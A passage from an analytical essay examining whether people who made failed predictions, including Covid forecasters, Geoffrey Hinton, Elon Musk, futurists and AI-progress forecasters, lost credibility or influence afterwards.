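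At the death rate Bhattacharya suggested, 0.01%, Covid would have killed about 33,000 Americans even if every one of them had caught it. It eventually killed more than 1.1 million. Bhattacharya can reply that his figure was conditional and that he was asking for more testing. A month later, his study produced a death rate at least twelve times as high, which was probably still too low.

Marty Makary, a surgeon at Johns Hopkins University, made a forecast that was easier to check. The *Wall Street Journal* published his article "We'll Have Herd Immunity by April" on 18 February 2021. Herd immunity means that too few people are left to infect for the virus to keep spreading. His main claim, as quoted by MediaVillage, was "At the current trajectory, I expect COVID will be mostly gone by April". The article got more than 220,000 interactions on Facebook, according to Science Feedback's *Misleading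 Wall Street Journal opinion piece makes the unsubstantiated claim*.

In mid-April, the United States was still recording about 70,000 new cases a day, nearly as many as when he wrote. Cases did drop to about 12,000 a day in June, so for a few weeks he may have looked early rather than wrong. Then the delta variant drove them above 150,000 a day, and more than half of all American Covid deaths came after his article. The words "at the current trajectory" left him some room to deny that he had been wrong, but the headline, which an editor may have written, had no such qualification.

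In March 2025, the Senate confirmed President Trump's nominations of Bhattacharya as director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the world's medical research, and Makary as commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Bhattacharya also led the CDC temporarily. In July 2026, he attacked Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known adviser on the virus, according to CBS News' *Acting CDC director says Fauci "abused the place of power" during the COVID pandemic*. The Senate approved a permanent CDC director in August, as Cameron reports in *Trump CDC pick Erica Schwartz confirmed*. In September, Bhattacharya proposed more funding for young scientists to rebuild confidence in public health (Etzel, 2026, *NIH director proposes overhaul of research to boost public trust*). He was still running the NIH in mid-November, when he appointed a new head of its infectious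 disease institute (Newsroom America, 2026, *NIH Names Dr. John H. Powers III Permanent Director of NIAID*).

Makary resigned in May 2026. This Was News' *News on May 12, 2026* (2026) summarises an Associated Press report that attributes his resignation to conflicts with drug companies, vaping lobbyists and anti-abortion groups, and to low morale at the agency. The summary mentions his criticism of Covid policies but not his prediction of herd immunity. By December, the FDA was about to get its second acting commissioner since he left (Bascom and Cooper, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*, 2026). The press still covered Makary after he resigned. When he accused the White House in November of giving in to lobbyists, the reports that followed included Raw Story's *Ex-Trump health official breaks from admin to go public with corruption claims* (2026).

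### Did politics matter more than accuracy?

Democrats also gave a post to someone whose forecast had been badly wrong. In March 2020, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, a former adviser to President Obama, said that the United States would have 100 million cases within four weeks. The country had confirmed about one million by then, and his figure was far too high even counting undetected infections. That November, Joe Biden put him on his transition's Covid advisory board.

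On 10 June 2020, Ashish Jha, then at Harvard, said that US Covid deaths would pass 200,000 in September if the current death rate continued. Ioannidis and colleagues cited his prediction as an example of failed forecasting because daily deaths fell over the next two weeks. Deaths rose again over the summer, and the total passed 200,000 on 22 September. Biden made Jha his Covid response coordinator in 2022.

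In these four cases, political alignment explains the appointments better than accuracy does. Biden chose one adviser who had been very wrong and one who had been right. Trump chose two whose mistaken predictions suited opponents of restrictions. Ioannidis, who had made much the same mistake as Bhattacharya, said he had no political agenda, and neither president gave him a comparable post.

Four people is a small sample, though, and the selection effect applies here too, since three of them are on the list partly because they got important jobs after making a mistake. Nobody seems to have checked whether accurate pandemic forecasters did better than inaccurate ones with similar politics. Makary might also have got the FDA job if he had been more cautious. His bold article may have brought him to the attention of people in Trump's circle, but his books and television appearances may have done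 so too.

Defenders of these forecasters offer another explanation, that the forecasters were right about other things. Ioannidis said in March 2020 that officials lacked good data, and they did. He also suspected, correctly, that the World Health Organization's early figure of 3.4% for the share of patients who died was far above the death rate among everyone infected. Ioannidis and colleagues were also right that the risk of death rose very steeply with age. They list several alarming projections that failed, including one by Massachusetts General Hospital that Georgia could have more than 23,000 deaths within a month of reopening, when it had 896. They warned early that frightened patients with heart attacks were staying away from hospitals. Makary later published a list of ten mistakes he thought health officials had made, and Science Feedback found that it mixed accurate information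 with unsupported claims.

It's reasonable to judge someone on a whole track record instead of the worst forecast in it, but the defenders have mostly picked out the successes, just as Fund picked out the highest numbers in Ferguson's ranges. Some have also been careless. Scientific American's *The Ioannidis Affair*, which argued that scientists had overreacted to him, now carries a list of corrections, including one for leaving out criticisms of how the Santa Clara study found its participants. Someone could also be right that lockdowns would do harm and still be wrong about how many people the virus would kill, though that might not have mattered to a president who mainly wanted someone to oppose lockdowns.

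### Certain and uncertain announcements

In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) tested whether sounding less certain protects a forecaster who turns out to be wrong, which can't be determined from individual careers. In November 2020, before most people knew how well the Covid vaccines worked, they asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a new vaccine. In one version, the official confirmed that it was 60% effective and said it would allow the government to lift restrictions. In the other, the official said it was between 50 and 70% effective, explained that the data didn't allow a more precise figure, and said the government might be able to lift restrictions. All the participants then read that the best research put the figure nearer to 40%.

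Participants initially trusted both officials equally, so sounding certain brought no benefit. After the bad news, they trusted both less, but the certain official lost more trust. The difference was a modest 0.34 standard deviations. If trust followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen participant who had heard the uncertain official would be more trusting than a randomly chosen participant who had heard the certain one about 60% of the time.

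In the laboratory tests of individual advisers, the cautious person had often turned out to be right. In this experiment the cautious official was wrong too, since 40% is outside the range of 50 to 70%, which makes the test closer to the choice a real forecaster faces. But the cautious official was also less wrong, gave a reason for being unsure and promised less about restrictions, and any of these could have made the error less damaging. The participants also had little trust in the real government's handling of the pandemic (2.1 out of 5 on average), and they only had to imagine the week between the announcement and the bad news.

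The certain announcement also reduced people's willingness to get vaccinated more than the uncertain one did. In an investment study that Batteux and colleagues mention, by contrast, investors lost trust in forecasters who had ignored uncertainty and been wrong, but did not move their money. Results from other studies they cite differ on how much false certainty hurts forecasters. People judged intelligence forecasters less harshly after a terrorist attack if the forecasters had admitted to being unsure, but a study of geological forecasts found no clear difference.

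*Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) found more of a trade-off in five survey experiments with over 6,000 Americans. Playing down the uncertainty in Covid projections could raise support for science-based policies in the short term, whereas emphasising it sometimes reduced trust. When the projections were later reversed, the early gain could shrink or turn into a loss of trust. Sounding certain might therefore help a scientist who expects to need the public's support only once, but it is riskier for one who has to present a new projection next month.

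The two studies had different results on whether certainty helps at first. One possible reason is that even the "certain" official in Batteux and colleagues' study admitted that the vaccine might not work for everyone. The way people express doubt could matter too. An earlier study of an imaginary pandemic, which Batteux and colleagues also cite, found that people trusted an official less after hearing vague statements like "we are not sure exactly how effective it will be". People can at least tell how much the official knows from a range such as 50 to 70%.

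Kreps and Kriner also found that criticism of the science did more damage when it came from Democratic politicians than from Republican ones. Americans expected Republicans to attack Covid models, so they may have learned little from hearing them do so. If so, forecasters could lose more influence when someone on their own side points out their errors.

### Trust in scientists after Covid

Failed forecasts might also have damaged trust in scientists as a group. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in October 2023, then rose to 76% a year later. Among Republicans, it fell from about 85% to 61% before rising to 66%, while it stayed close to 90% among Democrats.

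Bad forecasts can't easily explain such a large difference between the parties, because supporters of both were given the same forecasts. Republicans may have noticed different errors, or remembered them longer, but they were also more likely to dislike school closures and vaccine mandates. The surveys don't separate anger about policies from disappointment with predictions.

Trust in science rose in some places when the pandemic began. *An anchor in troubled times* compares German surveys from before and during the pandemic. Fewer than half of Germans said they trusted science in September 2019, but 73% did in April 2020 and 60% did that November. Scientists were making some of their least accurate forecasts that spring, so people were evidently responding to something other than accuracy, perhaps the feeling that they needed scientists.

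Asking people directly doesn't settle the matter either. *Trust in science during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed South African internet users, inviting them to describe how their trust had changed. Fewer than half mentioned any effect of the pandemic, and most of those reported either a loss of trust or little change. People who had little trust in science at the time of the survey were the most likely to report a loss. Some of them may have lost trust because of Covid, while others may never have had much and saw the pandemic as a good reason to say so.

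The general loss of trust didn't hurt the people whose forecasts had failed most visibly, at least in America. Confidence in scientists was still well below its 2020 level when Trump chose Bhattacharya and Makary, and their quarrel with the scientific establishment was probably part of their appeal. If their mistakes did contribute to the decline, they mostly hurt other scientists, as Ehrlich's failed predictions of famine may have hurt other environmentalists.

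## Failed technology predictions

People who predict a technology too early can often say later that only the date was wrong, an excuse that Covid forecasters rarely had. Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk, two of the best-known technology forecasters, have both used this excuse and are still very influential.

### Geoffrey Hinton on radiologists

In 2016, Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that within five years AI would do better than radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, though a longer version of the quotation in The New Republic includes "it might be 10 years". He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that none of the other AI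 researchers on stage objected and that he found the argument compelling himself.

Gans separates Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists from his prediction that AI would take over reading scans. Hinton was an expert on what AI could do, but the advice also depended on how hospitals work, which he knew much less about.

The advice was bad. The number of US radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The Mayo Clinic has 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. There still aren't enough radiologists. Their average salary in 2025 was $571,000, up 9% in a year, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (2026).

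The ledger marks the prediction as missed because of these numbers, but they don't really test it. Even if AI read scans better than people do, hospitals might still need more radiologists. Reading scans takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time, and Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A better reason to count the prediction as wrong is that in 2025 most AI systems could still look for only one kind of problem in one kind of image, so a radiologist would have needed dozens of them to get through a day's work. Hinton's fallback deadline of ten years ran out in November 2026, and he had already conceded that June that the change was happening much more slowly than he had predicted.

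Hinton's first correction was fairly grudging. In May 2025, he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. But if he meant only image analysis, he had no good reason to tell hospitals to stop training radiologists, who also do other work.

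He was more candid in the June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), where he called it "a bad prediction" and explained what he had missed. He hadn't realised that cheaper readings would lead doctors to order more scans. He had also based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who didn't much like people and had taken a job that involved only interpreting scans. (He remembered the remark as part of a lecture at a hospital, not a public statement. He may have said it there too, but there is a video of him saying it at the conference.)

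The failed prediction doesn't seem to have hurt Hinton's general standing. He shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, three years after his first deadline passed. Like Ehrlich's Crafoord Prize, the Nobel rewarded research rather than forecasting, so it's weak evidence about whether people trust his predictions. The June interview is better evidence. Minutes after he explained his mistake, the conversation moved on to other jobs, and he predicted that AI would replace everyone who works in call centres.

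Hinton may have lost some influence on the narrower question of AI and jobs. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites radiology as an example of how warnings about job losses may be exaggerated, and quotes the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings making a similar point. Nobody has measured whether this makes people take Hinton's newer warnings less seriously. The prediction may have harmed other people more than it harmed him. The doctor writing in The New Republic knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of predictions like Hinton's.

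### Elon Musk's deadlines

Hinton is known for one failed prediction, but Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, has made dozens. He has been predicting dates for self-driving cars since 2013. These are some of his main forecasts about cars and AI.

| Date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Full autonomy in about three years | Missed |
| October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Missed |
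| February 2019 | Full self-driving is "feature complete" by the end of the year | Missed |
| April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Missed; the service began in 2025 |
| January 2021 | Teslas drive themselves more reliably than a human that year | Missed |
| April 2024 | AI is smarter than any one human around the end of 2025 | Missed |
| January 2025 | Paid, unsupervised rides in Austin in June 2025 | Began that month, but with a safety monitor in the car |
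| April 2025 | Millions of Teslas are fully autonomous in the second half of 2026 | Almost certain to miss; Texas had 1,958 Tesla robotaxis registered on 4 December |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis are available to about half the US population by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| August 2026 | AI does anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027 | Open |

A table of famous forecasts could easily leave out the successes. In *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?*, Greenberg and M. tried to avoid this by collecting every Musk prediction they could find, on any subject, whose deadline had passed. Only 7 of the 43 predictions (about 16%) came true on time. For predictions about Tesla and cars, it was 2 of 17.

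Musk has said that he aims for dates he has a 50% chance of meeting. If that were true and the predictions were independent, he would do this badly less than once in 200,000 tries. The predictions aren't independent, because many are about the same technology, and journalists may have made his failures easier to find than his successes. But his success rate would be 50% only if Greenberg and M. had missed 29 successful predictions and no failed ones.

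Musk has also sometimes sounded more confident than someone giving even odds. In February 2019, he said he was "certain" that Tesla would finish full self-driving that year, and added, "That is not a question mark." His failed April 2024 forecast about AI was much more cautious, since he called it a guess and said "probably". The August 2026 forecast has no such qualification.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies, thinks that Musk essentially repeated his first forecast and quietly moved the date from 2025 to 2027 (*Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, 2026). That's a little unfair, since the new forecast covers only digital work. Musk moved the date by two years in 28 months, so the predicted wait has shrunk from about 20 months to 16. Marcus seriously doubts the new forecast too, but its deadline is still more than a year away.

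Musk gave other dates in the same few months. In July, he said that AI might surpass human intelligence within five years (Ingham 2026, *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*). In September, he said that it could outperform people in every field by the end of 2027 or 2028 (Mehta 2026, *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*). He may mean different things by these predictions, but several dates give him several chances to be right, and his admirers will probably remember whichever one proves correct.

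Marcus has tried to make Musk's errors cost him money by offering to bet against his forecasts. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) challenged an earlier forecast about AI. Marcus offered to bet $1 million against the April 2024 forecast, and he reports in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. He offered another million in 2026. Musk didn't respond to either million-dollar offer. He could easily afford to lose, but a lost bet would have given critics a memorable story, as Ehrlich's cheque to Simon did.

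### What the missed deadlines have cost

The clearest consequences have been legal, and most concern how Tesla marketed its cars. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles found that Tesla had broken state law by using the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleadingly (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The judge in the case described the name Autopilot as part of a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (Electrek, 2026). The judge wanted to suspend Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days, but Tesla changed its marketing and avoided the suspension.

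Customers have had mixed results in suing Tesla. One group of buyers accused the company of false promises about self-driving, and Tesla replied that there was no proof they had all seen the statement in question (Law360, *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*). In October 2026, an appeals court ruled that the buyers couldn't sue as a group (Ehsan, 2026, *Tesla Just Won in Court*). A month earlier, Tesla had settled a lawsuit over a fatal crash in which a car using Autopilot hit a parked fire truck, so no jury got to consider how Musk had promoted the system (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*).

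Tesla investors also sued over Musk's statements about when self-driving would be ready. A judge dismissed the case in 2024, accepting Tesla's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery", meaning vague optimism. This is a legal form of plausible deniability, since the court in effect expected investors to discount an executive's enthusiasm. In a case that wasn't about a technology forecast, a judge in July 2026 upheld a verdict that Musk had defrauded Twitter investors in 2022, which could cost him up to $2.6 billion (Stan, 2026, *Judge upholds Musk Twitter investor fraud verdict*).

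It's harder to tell whether the failed forecasts have reduced investors' confidence in Musk. Tesla's stock fell after the October ruling even though Tesla had won, so a single day's price is weak evidence. Comparing the price before and after each deadline wouldn't help much either, because investors can usually see months ahead that Tesla will miss it. The market still values the company at more than a trillion dollars, but investors may have stopped believing Musk's dates while still expecting Tesla to eventually make a fortune from robotaxis.

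### What protected Hinton and Musk

Hinton and Musk had both done remarkable things besides forecasting, which can give people credibility as forecasters. *On Futurism*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that people would mostly ignore futurists with excellent track records unless they had some other "strong status base". Musk's achievements are also more closely related to his forecasts than Hinton's research is to hospital staffing. He had already built successful electric cars and reusable rockets when many people doubted he could, so his supporters have some reason to think he will deliver eventually.

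Musk is also extremely rich and owns X, where he had 218 million followers when Greenberg and M. wrote about him. Hinton kept his standing without a fortune or a platform of his own, so forecasters don't need them to stay influential, but they may explain why Musk can miss so many deadlines and keep his job. Cruise, General Motors's self-driving company, missed its target of launching a robotaxi service by the end of 2019. GM stopped funding the service in 2024, after heavy losses and a serious accident. Cruise's executives rarely appear on lists of failed technology forecasters, perhaps because they are no longer well known.

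Marcus mostly blames the media. He says technology reporters repeat Musk's predictions without looking at his record, as they did for years with driverless cars. He says political reporters are much tougher. His evidence is a handful of examples, including some journalists who did challenge Musk or other technology executives. If he's right, part of Musk's audience may never hear about his failed predictions.

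Both men were also right about the general trend. Radiologists now use AI to help interpret scans, and by November 2026 Tesla was running robotaxis without a supervisor in eight cities in Texas and Florida. Musk's record is therefore better than his missed dates alone suggest. But many people needed accurate dates. A medical student choosing a specialty in 2016 needed to know whether AI would replace radiologists in five years or in thirty, and a driver who paid for Full Self-Driving in 2019 probably expected to use it in that car.

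These explanations are hard to separate with only two people, especially two who are well known partly because they kept their influence. Admitting error doesn't clearly distinguish the two men either. Hinton explained his mistake in detail, but Musk has also said he has been wrong before and tends to be optimistic about timing.

### The wider record of futurists

In 2022, the programmer Dan Luu graded old predictions by people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Many of the predictions were too vague to score. Among the futurists who had made enough clear predictions, Michio Kaku got 3% right, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Patrick Dixon 10%. Still, Kaku has had a nationally syndicated radio show since 2006, and Google hired Kurzweil as a director of engineering.

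Luu thinks that futurists stay renowned by making a huge number of predictions and counting only the successes. Someone who gets 20 out of 500 right is only 4% accurate, but can still fill a talk with 20 impressive examples. Kurzweil's business partner, Peter Diamandis, claimed that 86% of Kurzweil's predictions had come true, but Luu could find only 7% that had on the list Diamandis cited. The correct ones tended to be safe, such as that the economy would not collapse.

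*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) is more favourable. Karnofsky asked a research group, Arb, to grade predictions, mostly looking at least 30 years ahead, from the non-fiction of three science fiction writers. He chose the writers because they were famous for their stories and not for being right about the future. He left near misses and ambiguous cases out of his percentages, so the third column here shows the results with all of them counted as wrong.

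| | Correct, by Karnofsky's method | Correct, if unclear cases and near misses count as wrong | Correct among difficult predictions, by Karnofsky's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 44% | 35% | 48% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 47% | 40% | 58% |
| Robert Heinlein | 32% | 28% | 6% |

Luu objects that the grading was too generous, and that some of the "correct" predictions, like a statement that something "may well" happen, weren't really predictions. But Luu agrees that the three novelists did much better than the professional futurists, even under stricter scoring. This fits Tetlock's finding that prominent experts tend to be more overconfident, though two different groups of graders produced the scores.

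The two also disagree about Kurzweil, whose record Karnofsky puts somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu seems to have the better case. Karnofsky relied partly on a study in which volunteers graded 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. Of all the volunteers' votes, 12% were "true", but only three predictions had an average rating that rounded to "true". Karnofsky took the 12% to be the share of predictions that the volunteers had rated true.

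Karnofsky distinguishes between being overconfident and having nothing worthwhile to say. He cites *The Year 2000*, a famous book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener whose forecasts turned out to be about 45% accurate. That could be quite good for difficult questions, but one of Karnofsky's colleagues interpreted Kahn and Wiener as being 90 to 95% confident. At 95%, their Brier score would be about 0.50, twice as bad as if they had given every forecast a 45% chance.

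Neither review tracked what happened to a futurist's audience after a failed prediction, so they show only that someone can be very inaccurate and still be famous. Pessimists about technology can be just as wrong. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu examines Zitron, a popular critic of the industry who said in November 2024 that Meta, the owner of Facebook, was "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026. Zitron gave no deadline, so readers who agree with him can keep expecting Meta to fail.

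## Predictions about AI progress

Musk expected too much of AI by 2025, while Zitron has consistently expected too little. Experts have also erred in both directions. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews a 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach certain milestones. Their predictions were too early for six milestones and too late for six others. Only one result fell outside their 90% confidence range, about what good calibration would produce. But in the past two years, most forecasters have erred in the same direction.

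### Who underestimated AI

In March 2025, Benjamin Todd argued in an article that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, by 2030. Many readers accused him of repeating company hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published 18 months later, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI researchers somewhat less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd thinks that reading the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have given fairly accurate forecasts, though this is generous to the leaders because it allows up to three times as long as they predicted.

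Some of the forecasts below come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a separate survey. The last row comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI overtakes people during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, graded it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which also gives the survey's result for SWE-bench.

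| Measure | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Too low |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 | Too low |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 | Too low |
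| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | Too low |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 2025 survey: 62% | 82% | Too low |
| FrontierMath | 2025 survey: 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 2025 survey: 88% | 81% | Too high |
| SWE-bench Verified | *AI 2027*: 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too high |

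Most of these errors are underestimates, but "almost everyone" is too strong for 2025. The median respondent in the survey that Epoch AI reviewed was nearly right about FrontierMath and a little too optimistic about SWE-bench. Todd's FrontierMath forecast was higher than most of the LEAP panel's but lower than the survey's median, even though his was for a year later. These results depend heavily on whom the researchers ask.

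Todd gives two reasons for predicting progress that was too slow. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and many of Todd's forecasts fell between the new trend and the old one. Todd also hadn't appreciated that when scores grow by a constant percentage, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Forecasts that assume a two-point gain will be followed by another two-point gain soon become too low.

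AI progress surprised forecasters most in mathematics. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize, in about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. AI solved one in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few to predict the progress in maths. Gary Marcus, who has documented many of Musk's errors, had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

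Todd belonged to the LEAP panel and was partly assessing his own forecasts, but he does report his worst miss. None of these reviews tracked what happened to the forecasters afterwards. Scattered figures exist on the audiences, jobs and company valuations of the best-known forecasters, but nobody seems to have compared their citations, invitations to testify or funding before and after an error.

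### Superforecasters

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tested forecasters more formally by asking 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity and about nearer-term events that would show who was accurate. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities these forecasters assigned to four AI results that later happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
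|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition maths) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' Brier score is about 0.82 and the experts' is about 0.58, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. But all four questions depended on how fast the same kind of AI would improve, so the errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

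Across all 38 questions with known answers, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The superforecasters tended to doubt rapid change, which made their forecasts worse on AI but better than the experts' on green technology, where everyone was too optimistic. They expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

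The evidence on superforecasters' standing since then is impressionistic. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, is sceptical of predictions of superintelligence but cites the 2.3% forecast as a reason to take them more seriously. That suggests superforecasters have lost some authority on AI, though they seem to have kept it on forecasting in general. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute still used their median as the human standard for AI systems to beat, and planned to recruit them for a new round that autumn. Figures on Good Judgment's clients or fees would be a better measure, but the company doesn't appear to have published any.

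The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that both groups expected more from AI in spring 2026 than they had nine months earlier. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, had disputed an earlier summary by the institute, saying in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that "bullish" was the wrong word for their views on how soon AI would beat them. The institute corrected its first LEAP report after an outside critic found that it had misdescribed a survey question (the correction is in *Introducing LEAP*).

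### Ed Zitron

Zitron was far more confident in his wrong predictions. When Google forecast that its Gemini chatbot would reach 500 million users by the end of the year, he called the number "so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired", and named the chief executive. Gemini reached 750 million users. He also thought it implausible that Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, could sell for even $10 billion. It sold for $60 billion in 2026, according to *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026). Zitron also said the AI bubble would pop no later than the second quarter of 2026, but that quarter passed without a crash.

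Luu interprets some of Zitron's statements as claims to be at least 99.9999% sure. That takes angry rhetoric very literally, but Zitron's record would be terrible even if he had meant 95%. To find predictions, Luu asked ChatGPT for a list, read the posts it linked to and removed any predictions that couldn't turn out false. The resulting list is not a full track record, and Luu clearly strongly dislikes Zitron's writing. But Luu owns AI shares mainly through index funds, and defended Zitron against a Reddit user who had marked one of his predictions as failed. Zitron had said that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money.

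According to a *Wired* profile that Tsai quotes, Zitron's newsletter had more than 80,000 subscribers and his podcast had reached the top 20 technology shows on Spotify. Zitron told *Wired* that his public relations firm hadn't lost any business because of his attacks on the AI industry. *The AI Hater's Manifesto* (Zitron, 2026) was still advertising a premium newsletter at $70 a year in August 2026. But as with the StockTwits accounts, a single count can't show whether anyone left after a failed prediction.

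Journalists have also kept interviewing Ed Zitron. Heer (2026), in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, complains that *Vanity Fair* asked Zitron only one question about his wrong predictions, which he dismissed by saying he had learned a lot since. Heer would prefer the press to use more accurate critics, and thinks people remember Zitron as more reasonable than he is because he writes so much.

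Zitron's fans make further excuses for him. Luu found in online discussions that fans often denied he had ever said AI couldn't improve, or insisted that he was just early. Some, like Scott Adams's followers in 2016, don't think he was wrong at all, and wrote to Luu to argue that AI models hadn't improved since 2023 or 2024.

Some of Zitron's doubts about the industry's finances may yet prove right. In October 2026, the AI Forecast Ledger linked to a report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. He may also have become more careful. Luu found that most of Zitron's predictions after November 2025 were either unfalsifiable or not yet due, though recent predictions are less likely to have come due.

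### Dario Amodei

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the opposite mistake in March 2025, when he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and perhaps nearly all of it within a year. By September, AI was nowhere near writing 90% of the world's code. Amodei said that autumn that the forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. He had never specified whose code he meant, but most listeners would have assumed he meant the whole industry's. Hinton narrowed his radiology forecast in much the same way.

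Even a correct forecast about code might have misled people about what would happen to programmers. The AI Forecast Ledger, which tracks Amodei's claim, compares it with a study which found that AI coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review the code. Running a project is also evidently much harder for AI than writing most of the code. According to Anthropic's own figures, its AI was leading about 26% of the company's AI research and development work by August 2026.

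Investors don't seem to have punished Amodei. They valued Anthropic at about $60 billion around the time of the forecast and at $183 billion that September, when the six months ran out. A year later, its annualised revenue was about $65 billion. Unlike most of the evidence on AI forecasters, these figures are measurements, but like Tesla's share price, they mainly reflect what people thought of the company and its products, not of his forecasts. Despite his earlier miss, Musk's latest AI deadline got more than 1.5 million views on X in its first few days, according to Marcus.

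Many people had discounted forecasts like Amodei's from the start. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, a version of Todd's 2025 article, wrote that it was AI executives' "job to overhype" and that their statements were weak evidence. Amodei has an interest in convincing investors that AI will improve quickly. An audience that already assumes he is exaggerating has little reason to trust him less after a missed deadline.

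He has a more important forecast that is still unresolved. In January 2025, he said that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. If the forecast fails, it will be hard to explain away because he didn't limit it to one company or one kind of work.

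### Daniel Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo gained influence from a forecast that was mostly right. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay describing how AI might develop in each of the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says "He got it all right", then qualifies this to "not literally all".

The actual record is good but less miraculous. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of the essay's predictions.

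| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

Just over half of the predictions were completely right, which is impressive for such specific claims about a fast-changing field. The grader spent only about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing a draft to Eli Lifland, who was working with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*.

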